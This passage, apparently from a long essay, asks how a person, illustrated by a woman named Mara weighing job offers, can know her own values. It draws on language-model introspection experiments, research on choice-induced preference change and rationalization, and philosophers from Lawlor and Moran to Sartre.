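When a person's report doesn't match her choices, the report may be wrong or the estimate of her weights may be. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity with language models, because they can train the weights in. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on choices by 100 fictional characters, each with random weights on five attributes. The training examples never included the weights. The models learned to choose in nearly the same way as the characters. In separate conversations, they reported weights that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. The correlations were close to zero for the original models' guesses, so common sense can't explain the result. After further training on correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half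 rose to about 0.75. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found that a model can learn to choose well before it can report accurately. At one stage of training, a model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the weights it was meant to learn, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report.

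Because the models couldn't see their earlier choices when they reported, these experiments show that a system can describe its weights accurately without observing its own behaviour. Atkinson and colleagues also examined whether the same parts of the network drove the choices and the reports. This was more often true of accurate models, though accurate and less accurate models overlapped. They point out that a model could also report correctly through a process unrelated to the one behind its choices, and the same might be true of people. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspect, since training a model to choose in a certain way may also have trained it to describe itself that way. The experiments also don't establish how people report their weights. Mara wasn't trained to have hers, and a network that has learned the tastes of fictional characters may have little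 in common with someone remembering her own decisions.

### From a task to a life

Even if Mara could report the weights behind a hundred imaginary choices very accurately, she would still have to work out what they imply about her values, because a weight depends on the options in the task. Cash and Oppenheimer define an attribute's weight as the difference in utility between its best and worst levels, divided by the sum of these differences across all attributes.

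Suppose, for example, that an extra €1,000 of salary adds 1 to Mara's utility and each hour of distance subtracts 2. In a task with salaries from €40,000 to €44,000 and distances from zero to six hours, salary can change her utility by up to 4 and distance by up to 12, so salary has a weight of 4/16, or 25%. If the salaries go up to €80,000, salary can change her utility by up to 40 and its weight rises to 77%, even though her preferences are the same. If she had done only the first task, she could truthfully report that salary had little effect on her choices and then take the job in the city because of its salary.

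People can also know what they look for in a description without knowing what they will like. In Cash and Oppenheimer's study of songs, participants chose from three descriptions that listed features such as tempo, length and decade, and then heard the songs. Only 40% gave their highest rating to the song they had chosen, when a third would have done so by chance. Among the rest, those whose stated and revealed weights were further apart tended to lose more enjoyment by their choice, but the correlation was weak, at 0.22. Knowing how much they value tempo may not help people much if they love a song for the singer's voice. Mara's three columns for money, family and helping could be missing something just as important, such as the friends she would leave behind.

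Finally, a report about weights describes how someone chose, and she may not approve of choosing that way. Mara might notice that money counted for a lot in her imaginary choices and wish that it hadn't. When she says that family comes first, she may mean that she would regret neglecting her parents more than being poor, or that she thinks people should put family first. Some philosophers would add that she is partly deciding what she values as she says it. She could sincerely mean any of these and still give money a weight of 0.4 in every task, and the weights wouldn't show that she was wrong about what she values.

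## How choosing changes what one values

Mara has treated her choices as evidence of values she already had. But turning down the job abroad may also have made her like it less. If choosing changes what people like, her choices partly produced the values she infers from them, and her self-report may agree with her choices for the same reason.

Suppose that when she left university, she had no preference between working near her parents and working far away, and that each choice raises the utility of the option she picked by 0.5 relative to the other. In the logit model, she would at first choose each option half the time. After one choice to stay near home, the probability that she would stay the next time would be 62%. After two it would be 73%, and after three 82%. The chance that her first four choices all go the same way is 37%, compared with 12.5% if her preferences never change.

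An observer who sees a woman refuse four distant jobs, and assumes her preferences are fixed, will conclude that she always wanted to be near her parents. He will predict her fifth choice well, because by then she does want that, but he will be wrong about why she refused the first job. Seeing more choices won't correct his mistake, because an accidental early refusal makes her more likely to refuse the next job too.

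Psychologists call this effect choice-induced preference change. They have studied it since the 1950s, mostly with an experiment that turned out to have a serious flaw.

### The free-choice paradigm

In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, such as a toaster and a radio. Each woman then chose one of two appliances to take home, and rated them all again. If she had first rated the two about equally, her rating of the one she chose tended to rise and her rating of the other tended to fall. This change is called the spreading of alternatives, and the procedure is called the free-choice paradigm.

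The usual explanation is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. Someone who chooses the toaster over the radio gives up whatever she liked about the radio. This is uncomfortable, and she can reduce the discomfort by deciding that the radio wasn't so good. Bem's self-perception theory makes the same prediction without assuming any discomfort. On this theory, she sees that she took the toaster and infers that she must like it.

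In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen pointed out that the ratings would spread apart even if nobody's preferences changed, because a rating is a noisy measure of how much someone likes a thing, and their choice adds information the first rating missed.

For example, suppose Mara rates a set of posters out of ten. Her true liking is 6 for half of them and 8 for the other half, and each rating is randomly one point too high or too low. An experimenter picks two posters that she rated 7. Each could be a 6 that she overrated or an 8 that she underrated, so there are four equally likely cases:

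| True liking of posters A and B | Her choice | True liking of chosen poster | True liking of rejected poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | Either | 6 | 6 |
| 8 and 8 | Either | 8 | 8 |
| 8 and 6 | A | 8 | 6 |
| 6 and 8 | B | 8 | 6 |
| Average | | 7.5 | 6.5 |

On average, her second ratings will match her true liking, so the chosen poster's rating rises from 7 to 7.5 and the rejected poster's falls from 7 to 6.5. The ratings are now one point apart, although she likes both posters as much as before.

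A control group that rates twice without choosing doesn't solve the problem if the researchers exclude some of the people who did choose. Many studies dropped anyone who chose the item they had rated lower, about a quarter of participants on average. Those people's first ratings were the most likely to be wrong, and the control group still contains people like them.

Chen and Risen demonstrated the artefact by having some people rate items twice before choosing. By the second rating, the gap between the items had already widened in favour of the one each person later chose, so the choice couldn't have caused the change.

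The artefact can produce even the detailed patterns that dissonance theory predicts. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed preferences and found a large spread after difficult choices but hardly any after easy ones. Most of the spread came from the rejected item falling when both items were attractive, and from the chosen item rising when both were unattractive. Dissonance theorists had expected these patterns because giving up something good or accepting something bad should cause the most discomfort.

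Chen and Risen offered a proof that the spread is always positive when preferences are fixed, but Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem is false as stated. The posters are a counterexample. If Mara rates one poster 9 and another 5, her true liking must be 8 and 6. She chooses the one she likes more, and when she rates them again, the gap shrinks on average from 4 to 2, which is a negative spread. The theorem does hold when the first ratings are equal.

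Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the paradigm is flawed, but argue that decades of positive results are still evidence of a real effect, because the bias could have been in either direction. However, experimenters usually chose items with equal or similar ratings, and the bias is upwards when ratings are equal, which weakens their argument.

### What remains without the artefact

Researchers can measure the artefact by having a comparison group choose after both ratings, as Chen and Risen did, and subtracting that group's spread from the spread of people who chose after the first rating but before the second. They can also make the choice independent of what people like. In 2010 Tali Sharot and her colleagues told people that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to read, and asked them to choose one. The screen actually showed only nonsense strings. The researchers then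 showed people the destination they had "chosen", and people rated it higher than before. When people knew that a computer had made the choice, their ratings didn't change.

Researchers often report such results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. When Izuma and Murayama combined four results from designs that dealt with the artefact, *d* was 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. In an earlier analysis of ordinary free-choice studies, *d* was 0.61. Some of the four results were weak on their own. Chen and Risen found no significant effect in their first experiment, and only a marginal one (*p* = 0.06) after making the choice more important to participants.

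The evidence has since become much stronger. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that avoided the artefact, with 2,191 participants in all. They found a *d* of 0.40 (confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no sign of publication bias. If people who chose and people in a control group differed by that much, a random chooser would show more spread than a random control about 61% of the time. So the effect is real, but about a third smaller than the older studies suggested.

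It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Sharot and her colleagues reported changes that persisted for three years, but Izuma and Murayama doubt that the long-term comparison was fair. The same participants made the comparison choices three years after their original ones, and by then they may have been choosing more or less erratically. The published results also showed no significant difference between the two conditions after three years. Mara's refusals are up to six years old, so she can't assume that they all still affect what she values.

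The holiday choices were hypothetical, so she should be a little careful about her imagined choices too. If she compares the same two jobs every evening for a month, her answers may become more consistent partly because she keeps answering. *Endogenous Formation of Preferences*, by Voigt, Murawski and Bode, used a more concrete measure, the amount people would pay for snacks, some of which they could buy afterwards. In some conditions, people offered more for a snack they had chosen and less for one they had rejected.

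### Liking a face one didn't choose

The largest effects occur when people are wrong about what they chose. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) swapped photographs to test whether people would come to prefer a face they had rejected. Forty participants chose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs. For six pairs, the experimenter handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen that face, but in three of these the photograph showed the face they had rejected. Participants then rated both faces, chose again from all 15 pairs with no swaps, and finally rated each face on its own.

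They noticed about a third of the swaps, counting those they mentioned only when the researchers asked at the end. The main results include the swaps they noticed:

| | No swap | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| First rating of the original choice, minus that of the rejected face | 1.49 | −0.35 |
| Picked the same face the second time | 93.3% | 56.6% |
| Final rating of the original choice, minus that of the rejected face | 1.2 | 0.2 |

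When participants hadn't noticed the swap, they repeated their original choice only 43.8% of the time and otherwise picked the face they had first rejected. They probably had a preference to begin with, because they nearly always chose the same face again when there was no swap.

The researchers swapped half of the six choices at random, so the face a participant ended up holding didn't depend on which one she liked, and the artefact can't explain the difference. The final ratings of people handed the left face and people handed the right one differed by *d* = 0.73.

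Participants might have come to like the rejected face more just by looking at it for longer. To test this, the researchers openly gave another group either the chosen or the rejected face to look at for ten seconds. After looking at the rejected face, people still repeated their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with about 62% for people the researchers had misled in a similar procedure without ratings.

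Johansson and colleagues conclude that believing one chose something, rather than choosing it, changes one's preferences. They can't separate the effect of this belief from the effect of explaining the choice, since everyone who was misled also gave reasons. Either way, if Mara accepts her mother's account of why Mara turned down the job abroad, she may come to value being near her parents more, even if they had nothing to do with her refusal.

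### Infants and blocks

Choosing seems to affect preferences even in infants, who can't yet tell stories about themselves. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking*, published in 2020 by Alex Silver, Aimee Stahl and their colleagues, reports seven experiments with 189 infants. Infants chose between two similar soft blocks. The researchers then took the chosen block away and offered the rejected one alongside a new block. Infants tended to pick the new one.

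This design can produce a version of the same artefact. Suppose an infant has a fixed ranking of the blocks A, B and C. If she picks A over B, three rankings are possible: A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B. The new block, C, ranks above B in two of them. If the three are equally likely, she will pick C over B two thirds of the time without any change in preference.

When an experimenter chose the first block for the infant, the avoidance disappeared. This rules out a simple attraction to new things but not an existing dislike of the rejected block, because the experimenter's choice wouldn't have revealed what the infant liked. Silver and colleagues concluded from the whole series of experiments that neither novelty nor existing attitudes explained the results. The infants would have had little sense of themselves as people who make good choices, so a wish to protect one's self-image probably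 can't fully explain why choosing changes preferences.

Adults don't always behave this way. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* raises similar doubts about experiments that measure preferences by later choices, and reports no evidence of preference change in an experiment that asked people to compare the items.

### A test with real money

Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, looked for the effect of a "mere choice", their term for one that reveals nothing about the chooser's preferences. They used gambles for real money. One target gamble paid £4.70 with a probability of 32% and £1.50 otherwise. Some participants first compared each target with a plainly worse gamble, perhaps one with only a 27% chance of the same top prize, so they chose the target. Others compared it with a plainly better gamble, so they turned the target down. Everyone then chose between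 the target and a third gamble that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse.

In the second stage, people who had taken the targets picked them about as often as people who had turned them down, whereas they should have picked them more often if choosing increases liking. The averages were 6.05 and 6.02 out of eight choices (*p* = 0.37), and 6.06 in a group that had never seen the targets before. The researchers had planned to analyse 650 people but ended up with 586 after excluding anyone who had chosen a plainly worse gamble. This made the test slightly weaker than intended, but the averages are so close that it hardly matters.

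Alós-Ferrer and Granic conclude that the effect is probably too small to require a major rethink of economic methods. This is reasonable for choices like the ones they tested, but they acknowledge that none of those involved a trade-off. Taking better odds over worse ones shouldn't cause regret, and it teaches people nothing about themselves except that they like better odds. Mara had to give up something she wanted whichever job she took, so dissonance theory predicts a change in her case but little or none among their participants.

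### From one option to a whole value

If refusing the job abroad changed only how much Mara values that job, the change would not matter much to her, because the job is gone. Her weights would be wrong only if refusing it had changed how much she cares about distance or money in general.

*How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (Hornsby and Love, 2020) proposes a model of how choosing changes preferences. In this model, each option is a point in a space of attributes, and a person tends to choose the option closest to her ideal point. After each choice, her ideal point moves to make the same choice more likely next time, and she pays more attention to the attributes that set the chosen option apart.

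In one simulation, a chooser started in the middle of the space and picked between two kinds of beer that tasted the same but had different-coloured labels. A few early choices happened to favour one colour. After 10,000 choices, the chooser strongly preferred that colour and paid close attention to it, although choosing it had never led to a better-tasting beer.

In one experiment, people voted for one of two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. When they then learned their candidate's view on an issue such as abortion, they became more likely to agree with it, whether it was traditionally left-wing or right-wing. Similarly, if Mara took her first job at the hospital because it replied first, she might have come to care more about public health.

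Hornsby and Love also cite a study of 283,000 British shoppers, who became more likely to buy a product again the more often they had already bought it. This is weaker evidence because fixed preferences could produce at least some of this pattern. People who have bought one brand of coffee twenty times mostly liked it from the start.

### Learning from one's own habits

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that the tendency to like something more because one chose it may be useful, even though it seems irrational. He uses "rationalization" to mean inventing the beliefs and desires that would have made an action reasonable, and then adopting them.

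His argument starts from the fact that instinct, habit and social norms guide behaviour alongside reasoning. Each carries information, because evolution shaped people's instincts, their own past successes and failures shaped their habits, and other people's experience shaped their norms. None of this information takes the form of beliefs or desires, so people can't reason with it directly. But they can watch what they do and ask what would have made it sensible.

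Cushman's example is an infant who crawls towards a drop and pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If she then explains her action to herself by adopting that belief, her explanation is wrong, because the belief didn't make her pull back. But the belief is true, and she can now use it in situations her instinct doesn't cover.

On this account, Mara may visit her parents every Sunday out of habit, without deciding to. The habit formed over years of good visits. If she concludes that she values time with her parents, she makes what she learned from those visits explicit, so she can weigh it against a salary.

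Cushman accepts that rationalizing would do harm if actions came only from sound reasoning or plain mistakes. Someone who wants a cookie, believes the cookies are in the kitchen and absent-mindedly walks to the living room would gain nothing by deciding that she never wanted one. But he claims that rationalizing helps on average, because actions also come from instincts, habits and norms, which are usually adaptive.

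Several commentators dispute that average. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) argues that Cushman goes too far in claiming that rationalizations are mostly right, because what works in some domains may fail in many important ones. Stafford doubts that rationalization is as common as Cushman suggests. People may have reasons they don't report, and striking cases, such as an amnesiac spy in a film or patients with surgically divided brains, show that rationalization can happen but not how often it does.

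In *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020) argue that repeated rationalizing would exaggerate whatever influences it picked up. They imagine someone who walks her dog along the road instead of the river, partly because of an impulse she isn't aware of, and decides she must be afraid of the river. The next day the impulse is still there, and the fear adds to it. If the impulse has a strength of 2 and she sets her fear each evening to match the total aversion she showed that day, her fear is 2 after the first day, 4 after the second and 6 after the third, although the river is no more dangerous.

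She could avoid this by subtracting the part of her behaviour that the impulse explains, but she would have to know how strong the impulse was. Mara would face the same difficulty if her belief that she was devoted helped cause each refusal and she then counted the refusal as further evidence of devotion.

Stanford and colleagues also point to experiments in which coherence made people's beliefs less accurate. People judged that a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, although the child's circumstances were the same. Stanford and colleagues suggest that rationalization survives mainly because it makes people predictable, and therefore more appealing as partners in cooperation.

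Their objection matters most if Mara wanted to go in all four imagined cases but lost her nerve each time. If she rationalizes her refusals as devotion to her parents, she may in time become devoted to them. Devotion would then partly explain her fourth refusal, though not her first. Cushman would call this rationalization useful only if her fear had reflected something real, such as how unhappy she would have been alone in a strange city.

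### Acting to impress one's later self

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011), consider a person whose values don't change but who later forgets them. She remembers what she did more reliably than why she did it, so she infers her values from her actions. If she foresees this, she has a reason to act in ways that will make a good impression on her later self.

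A simplified version of their model illustrates this. Suppose the free clinic asks Mara to give up a Saturday, which would lower her utility by 2 units. The good she does there is worth 3 units to her if she cares a lot about helping and 1 if she cares only a little, and the two possibilities are equally likely.

1. When she decides, she can feel how much she cares.

2. By next year she may have forgotten that feeling, though she will remember whether she went.

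3. If she has forgotten, she will use Bayes' rule to infer how much she cares from whether she went.

4. Believing that she cares is worth something to her, because it is pleasant or because it helps her keep her resolutions. Say it is worth 3 units if she is certain, and proportionally less if she isn't.

5. When she decides about the Saturday, she counts this future benefit along with the immediate costs and benefits.

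If Mara cares a lot, she goes anyway, since 3 is more than 2. If she cares only a little, going loses her 1 unit now. It can still be worth it, but only if she is likely to forget how little she cared. What she does then depends on how likely that is:

| Chance that she forgets | What she does if she cares only a little | What she concludes if she went and has forgotten why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | Stays at home | She certainly cares a lot |
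| 1 in 2 | Goes half the time | She cares a lot with a probability of 67% |
| Certain | Goes | She cares a lot with a probability of 50%, as before |

In the middle row, she always goes if she cares a lot and goes half the time if she cares a little, so having gone raises the probability that she cares a lot to 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%. That belief is worth 2 units, and she has a half chance of needing it, so its expected benefit is 1 unit. This equals what she loses by going, which is why she is willing to go only some of the time.

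In the bottom row, her attempt to impress herself fails because she would have gone whether she valued helping a lot or a little. She still goes because staying at home would convince her later self that she didn't care. An observer who applied the ordinary logit formula to her Saturday would see a sacrifice and raise his estimate of how much she values helping, when he should leave it unchanged.

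Bénabou and Tirole also expect commitments to escalate. The more someone has invested in part of her life, the more she gains from believing it matters, and so the more she will do to keep believing it. Mara has spent six years building a life near her parents. She may refuse the firm's offer partly because accepting would suggest to her that those years mattered less than she thought.

The model assumes that people do a lot of calculation, though not necessarily consciously. Its assumption about forgetting is plausible, given the experiment in which people who had written essays against their own opinions misremembered what they used to think. But by itself, the model explains only why someone might change her beliefs about her values, not how she could acquire a new value.

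### Adopting an imagined goal

In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (2022), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suggests that people get many of their values by treating their past behaviour as if it were a coherent agent's pursuit of a goal, and then adopting that goal. He calls the result a "fictitious imputed adopted telos" (*telos* is Greek for "goal").

Suppose Mara took the hospital job because it was the first offer she got, started donating because a colleague was collecting money, and helped at the clinic because the rota had a gap. She had no common purpose in doing these things. Looking back, she notices that someone who wanted to protect people's health would have done all three. She begins to think of herself as that sort of person, and next spring she applies to manage a vaccination programme. She was wrong to attribute this goal to her past self, but it now guides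 what she does.

This goes further than Cushman's proposal, in which the new desires are useful because they capture information already contained in instincts, habits or norms. Even if Mara's acts were accidents, the goal would give her a way to choose in situations unlike any of them.

Benson-Tilsen admits that his hypothesis is hard to tell apart from its rivals. Mara might have cared about people's health all along and only now noticed, or she might have learned to care through ordinary rewards, such as patients' gratitude. Under any of these explanations, she would look back, describe her past in terms of health and act on that description afterwards. The experiment with swapped faces is a rare case in which discovery can't be the explanation, because people came to prefer a face they had just rejected. But it tested preferences between photographs, which are very different from goals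 that organise someone's life.

He also admits that the hypothesis doesn't explain how people choose one interpretation of their past from the many that would fit. Here the person herself faces the underdetermination that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Mara's three acts would also fit someone who wanted her colleagues to like her, or who found it hard to say no. If she adopted one of those interpretations instead, her later choices might support it just as well.

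## Finding out what one values or deciding it

Mara's past fits both someone devoted to public health and someone who finds it hard to say no. Perhaps there is no fact about which she is until she adopts one of the descriptions. If so, she has nothing to infer, and when she asks herself what she wants, she is making a decision.

Philosophers' debate about finding out versus deciding has mostly concerned desires, which can be as narrow as wanting a cold drink. Mara's values also have to justify her preferences to her, and what counts as a justification seems at least partly up to her.

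### Katherine's second child

In *Knowing What One Wants*, the philosopher Krista Lawlor (2009) argues that people sometimes find out what they want by inference. Her example is Katherine, who is watching her young son sleep when she hears the words "have another" in her head. They startle her, and she can't tell whether they are an answer or a question.

Katherine starts to pay attention to her thoughts. While putting away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. When an acquaintance mentions being pregnant, Katherine feels something that could be envy. She says to herself, "I think I want another," and waits to see whether this continues to seem true. It may not. Going back over her daydreams, she may notice that the child in them is always just like her son, and imagine that she could freeze him in time. She then concludes that she wants this child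 all over again more than she wants a second one.

Lawlor's argument has roughly these steps:

1. Katherine's daydreams and pangs need explaining, and the best explanation may be that she has a certain desire.
2. Her first guess about the desire can be wrong, and later daydreams can correct it.
3. If she can be wrong about the desire, having it can't simply consist in believing that she has it.
4. So when she identifies it correctly, she has found something out.

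Lawlor gives two signs that a description is right. It explains the daydreams Katherine has been having, and it changes her later ones. She begins to feel hope or anticipation, and her question shifts from whether she wants a child to how she and her family might manage it. Lawlor admits that neither sign is conclusive, since some people will settle for any answer that ends the uncertainty.

The second sign is weak evidence of discovery, because Katherine would also start to feel hopeful and make plans if she had just made up her mind. An opponent could say that she began with a jumble of feelings and chose one way of organising them. But this doesn't fit the version in which she wants her son all over again. That desire looks much more like something she found, because it is hard to see why anyone would decide to want something she can't have and can't bring about.

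Katherine's evidence is very different from most of Mara's. She relies on images, feelings and words in her head, and Lawlor stresses that people don't usually have to wait and see what they do before they know what they want. In Katherine's case, past conduct is mainly a source of error. If she never settles the question, Lawlor expects her to feel pressure to describe herself in a way that fits her inaction, such as "I wanted it, but not enough." Mara, who has stayed in her hometown for six years, could easily describe herself to fit her inaction too.

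Still, Mara can use Lawlor's method alongside her record. Lawlor mentions that people sometimes learn what they wanted from their disappointment or joy at unexpected news, so Mara could imagine an email withdrawing the firm's offer and notice whether she feels relieved. In *How do we know our own desires?*, KatjaGrace (2016) describes doing something similar when she longs for something but doesn't know what. For example, she considers drinking some water and sees whether it appeals. She adds that if people mostly infer their desires this way, we should expect them to be wrong fairly often.

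### Desires that a rational person must know about

Sydney Shoemaker's view, as Lawlor presents it, leaves little room for searching to find out what one wants. If a rational person wants something and understands the word "want", she will normally say yes to "Shall I give you this?" and then also to "Do you want this?" So being rational and having the desire are enough for her to know, without evidence, that she has it.

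This is plausible for thirst. But Lawlor asks us to imagine someone saying to Katherine, "Shall I give you another child?" Katherine wouldn't simply know the answer. She would have to attend to the images and feelings the question provoked and work out what they meant, so she would still need to make an inference. Shoemaker himself had earlier doubted that desires have a general test like the one for beliefs, which is to ask what is true.

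Alex Byrne's *Knowing What I Want* gives a counterexample about belief. Pam has a new officemate called Andy, and his name is on the tip of her tongue. She can't say that she believes his name is Andy, but she must believe it, or nothing would explain why the name comes back to her on the train home. If a rational person can have a belief without being in a position to know she has it, there is no obvious reason she couldn't have a desire in the same way.

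Shoemaker's defenders could reply that Katherine has no desire either way until she knows of one. Lawlor thinks this misdescribes the search, because people who are searching often feel that there is an answer and that they would be better off knowing it. That feeling could be mistaken. But if the defenders were right, Mara's uncertainty would show that she had no relevant desire, which is a strong conclusion to draw from her finding a question hard.

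### Deciding what is worth wanting

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran starts from an observation by Gareth Evans. If someone asks you whether you think there will be a third world war, you don't look inside yourself. You think about the same things you would consider if the question were simply whether there will be one. Moran holds that people can approach their desires in a similar way, by asking what is worth wanting. His argument goes roughly as follows:

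1. Attitudes answer to reasons. Even someone who can't control her fear has to accept that it matters whether there is anything to be afraid of. Otherwise she can't make sense of what she feels as fear.
2. So a rational person can ordinarily settle what she wants by thinking about what is worth wanting, and her conclusion helps shape her desire.
3. If she instead studies herself as a spectator would, she may learn that she has a desire without seeing any reason to endorse it.
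4. So a spectator's knowledge of her own desire isn't ordinary self-knowledge, however accurate it is.

This seems to count against Mara's whole project. Suppose her choices imply a weight of 0.8 on family, where money has a weight of 1. She could say "Apparently I care a lot about my family" the way she would report a fact about a colleague. Moran would say she is estranged from her own desire if that is her only way of knowing it. On his view, she should be asking whether living near her parents is worth the salary. Switching from bank statements to daydreams wouldn't help, because he thinks inner evidence can leave her just as estranged.

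Moran accepts that people can't always answer in the way he recommends. Someone may stay angry although she sees no reason to be, and she may then need evidence to learn that she is angry. He regards this as a kind of failure, and treats the connection between people's desires and their views about what is worth wanting as an ideal of rationality, not a law of logic.

Lawlor replies that Moran confuses the question of what one wants with the question of what to want. Mara might want the job in the city and still conclude that she shouldn't take it. She might also pursue promotion for years because she believes it worthwhile, then realise that she never wanted it. If she is trying to decide what to want, it may help to know first what she already wants, however unreasonable.

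Byrne, whose view is closer to Moran's, proposes that people usually learn what they want by following a rule: if doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it. When a friend asks him whether he would like to eat at an Indian restaurant, he thinks about the food and the walk across the street, not about himself. The rule works because people tend to want what they believe is desirable, but Byrne allows for exceptions.

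In one of Byrne's examples, he is lying miserably on the sofa. He knows that a bike ride by the river would be pleasant and would cheer him up, but he doesn't want to go. Byrne also points out that the best option needn't be desirable. In another example, he dislikes a restaurant's food and his companion's conversation, and doesn't want to go. He goes anyway because it is his best option, since his companion would otherwise take offence and refuse to publish his poetry.

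The dinner also matters for how Mara reads her record. Byrne prefers going, all things considered, in the economists' sense of the word, but that doesn't show that he likes the food or the company. Mara likewise preferred to work at Christmas, given the overtime pay, but may not have wanted to be there at all.

Moya (2006) also argues, in *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility*, that Moran's account seems to lead to a circle or a regress for beliefs that people form by deliberating, and that it fits poorly with beliefs they form in other ways. The second problem probably applies to many of Mara's concerns, since people don't come to love their parents by deliberating.

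Moran (2007) answers a related complaint, that his account makes people too rational, by saying that reason comes in many varieties, some less articulate than others. This brings him closer to Lawlor. When Mara pictures her parents' kitchen and feels uneasy about leaving, Lawlor can treat the feeling as evidence of a desire, while Moran can treat it as an inarticulate awareness of something good about being there.

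Lawlor has the stronger argument about desires, since people can plainly discover wants they don't endorse. But Moran's third step is important for values, because a value has to justify Mara's choices to her. Her record can show what has moved her, but she still has to ask whether it should move her.

### Attitudes that change when people interpret them

According to Charles Taylor, how a person interprets an emotion partly makes it what it is. Lawlor reconstructs his view of desire from his writing on emotions. Someone who feels ashamed wants to hide, or wants her pride back, and she couldn't understand these desires without ideas such as dignity and respect. If she comes to understand her shame differently, she feels and wants something different.

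Suppose Mara feels a vague discomfort about leaving. If she takes it to be guilt, she might want to make things up to her parents, which she could do by paying for their care. If she takes it to be homesickness, she wants to be at home, and no payment would help. On Taylor's view, the interpretation she settles on partly determines what she wants.

He doesn't think Katherine can pick whichever description she likes. She has to "see-feel" that it is the right one. This protects his view from an obvious objection, that Katherine tried out a description and it didn't stick. But it also concedes a good deal to Lawlor, because if one description feels right and another doesn't, something about Katherine that was there before she described it must account for the difference.

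Moran accepts part of Taylor's claim. Someone who believes she is ambivalent may become ambivalent as a result, and someone who comes to see her pride as sinful has a different kind of pride from someone who enjoys it. But he thinks a self-description changes a person's state of mind only if she believes it, and she can't believe it at will. As the philosopher Lucy O'Brien notes, Moran still treats mental states as real and independent of what people say about them.

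The experiments with swapped photographs suggest that people can adopt a false interpretation of their past and then act on it. Taylor's claim is about present attitudes, so it doesn't entitle Mara to rewrite her past. Deciding today that her discomfort is homesickness might help make it so, but it can't change the fact that she refused the job three years ago out of fear, not love.

### Sartre's circle

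Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, describes a student who asked his advice during the Second World War. The student's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and his father had quarrelled with his mother and was inclined to collaborate. The student wanted to join the Free French Forces in England and avenge his brother. But his mother lived only for him, and he knew she would despair if he left.

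He decided to trust his feelings. If he loved his mother enough to give up everything else, he would stay, and if not, he would go. Sartre objected that he had no way of knowing how strong his love was:

1. He can measure the strength of his love only by what he does for her.
2. The act that would show he loves her enough to stay is staying.
3. He needs to know whether he loves her enough before he decides whether to stay.
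4. So he can't use his love to justify the decision.

If the student stays and then cites his love as the reason, he is appealing to a feeling that only his staying has established. Sartre calls this a vicious circle. He told the student that he was free and had to choose.

The second step ignores everything the student had done before. If he had already given up a place at a distant university to look after his mother, he had some measure of his love that didn't depend on what he did next. Mara's refusal of the job abroad gives her a similar measure of how much she values family. Suppose that job scored 2 points higher than the hospital on money, 6 points lower on family and the same on helping. Taken at face value, her refusal shows that family has at least a third of the weight of money. The new job scores 5 points higher on money and 6 points lower on family, so if she ignores helping,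 she should stay only if family has at least 0.83 times the weight of money.

Her earlier sacrifice is therefore some evidence of what she values, but not enough to settle her decision, because weights of 0.4 and 0.9 both fit it and favour different choices. Earlier acts remove the circularity completely only if they were at least as demanding as the one she is considering, and people tend to face Sartre's problem when they have never had to give up so much before.

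Imagined acts could fill the gap. Sartre wouldn't accept them, since he says a man can't prove he would give a friend a certain sum of money until he has given it. But Mara doesn't need proof. Imagined choices predict real ones imperfectly, and even imperfect evidence breaks the circle, because the act she is trying to justify is no longer the only measure of her love. Katherine's kind of evidence helps in the same way. Sartre's best reply comes from the novelist André Gide, who held that a genuine feeling is hard to tell from an acted one. Mara may be play-acting when she imagines refusing the job.

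Sartre also makes a stronger claim, that "there is no love apart from the deeds of love". On this view, the student's love is whatever his actions make it, so before he acts there is no fact about whether it is strong enough for any evidence to reveal. The claim seems too strong, because a prisoner who can do nothing for his mother may still love her. And even if deeds do form feelings, six years of Mara's deeds have already helped form hers.

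Sartre would answer that she still has to decide what those years mean. He tells of a Jesuit he met in prison who had grown up poor, lost his father, been unhappy in love and failed a military examination. The man took these setbacks as a sign that God intended him for religious life. Sartre points out that the man could equally have concluded that he should become a carpenter or a revolutionary, and that he alone was responsible for the interpretation.

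The comparison with Mara is imperfect because she chose to refuse two jobs, while most of the Jesuit's setbacks happened to him and so are weak evidence of what he valued. But even a correct account of her past choices wouldn't commit her to making the same choice again. In *Being and Nothingness*, Sartre describes a gambler who sincerely resolved to stop but finds, when he approaches the tables, that yesterday's resolution won't stop him unless he renews it.

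Moran uses the gambler to argue that people need both points of view on themselves. If the gambler treats his resolution as evidence of what he will do, he is no longer resolving anything, but if he declares himself free while ignoring his past lapses, he is deceiving himself. Mara should similarly use her record to judge whether she could keep a promise to come home every weekend, but she can't make the promise by predicting that she will come home.

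### Commitment when neither option is better

The philosopher Ruth Chang gives decisions a more limited role. She argues that people can create reasons by committing themselves, but only when the reasons they already have don't settle the matter.

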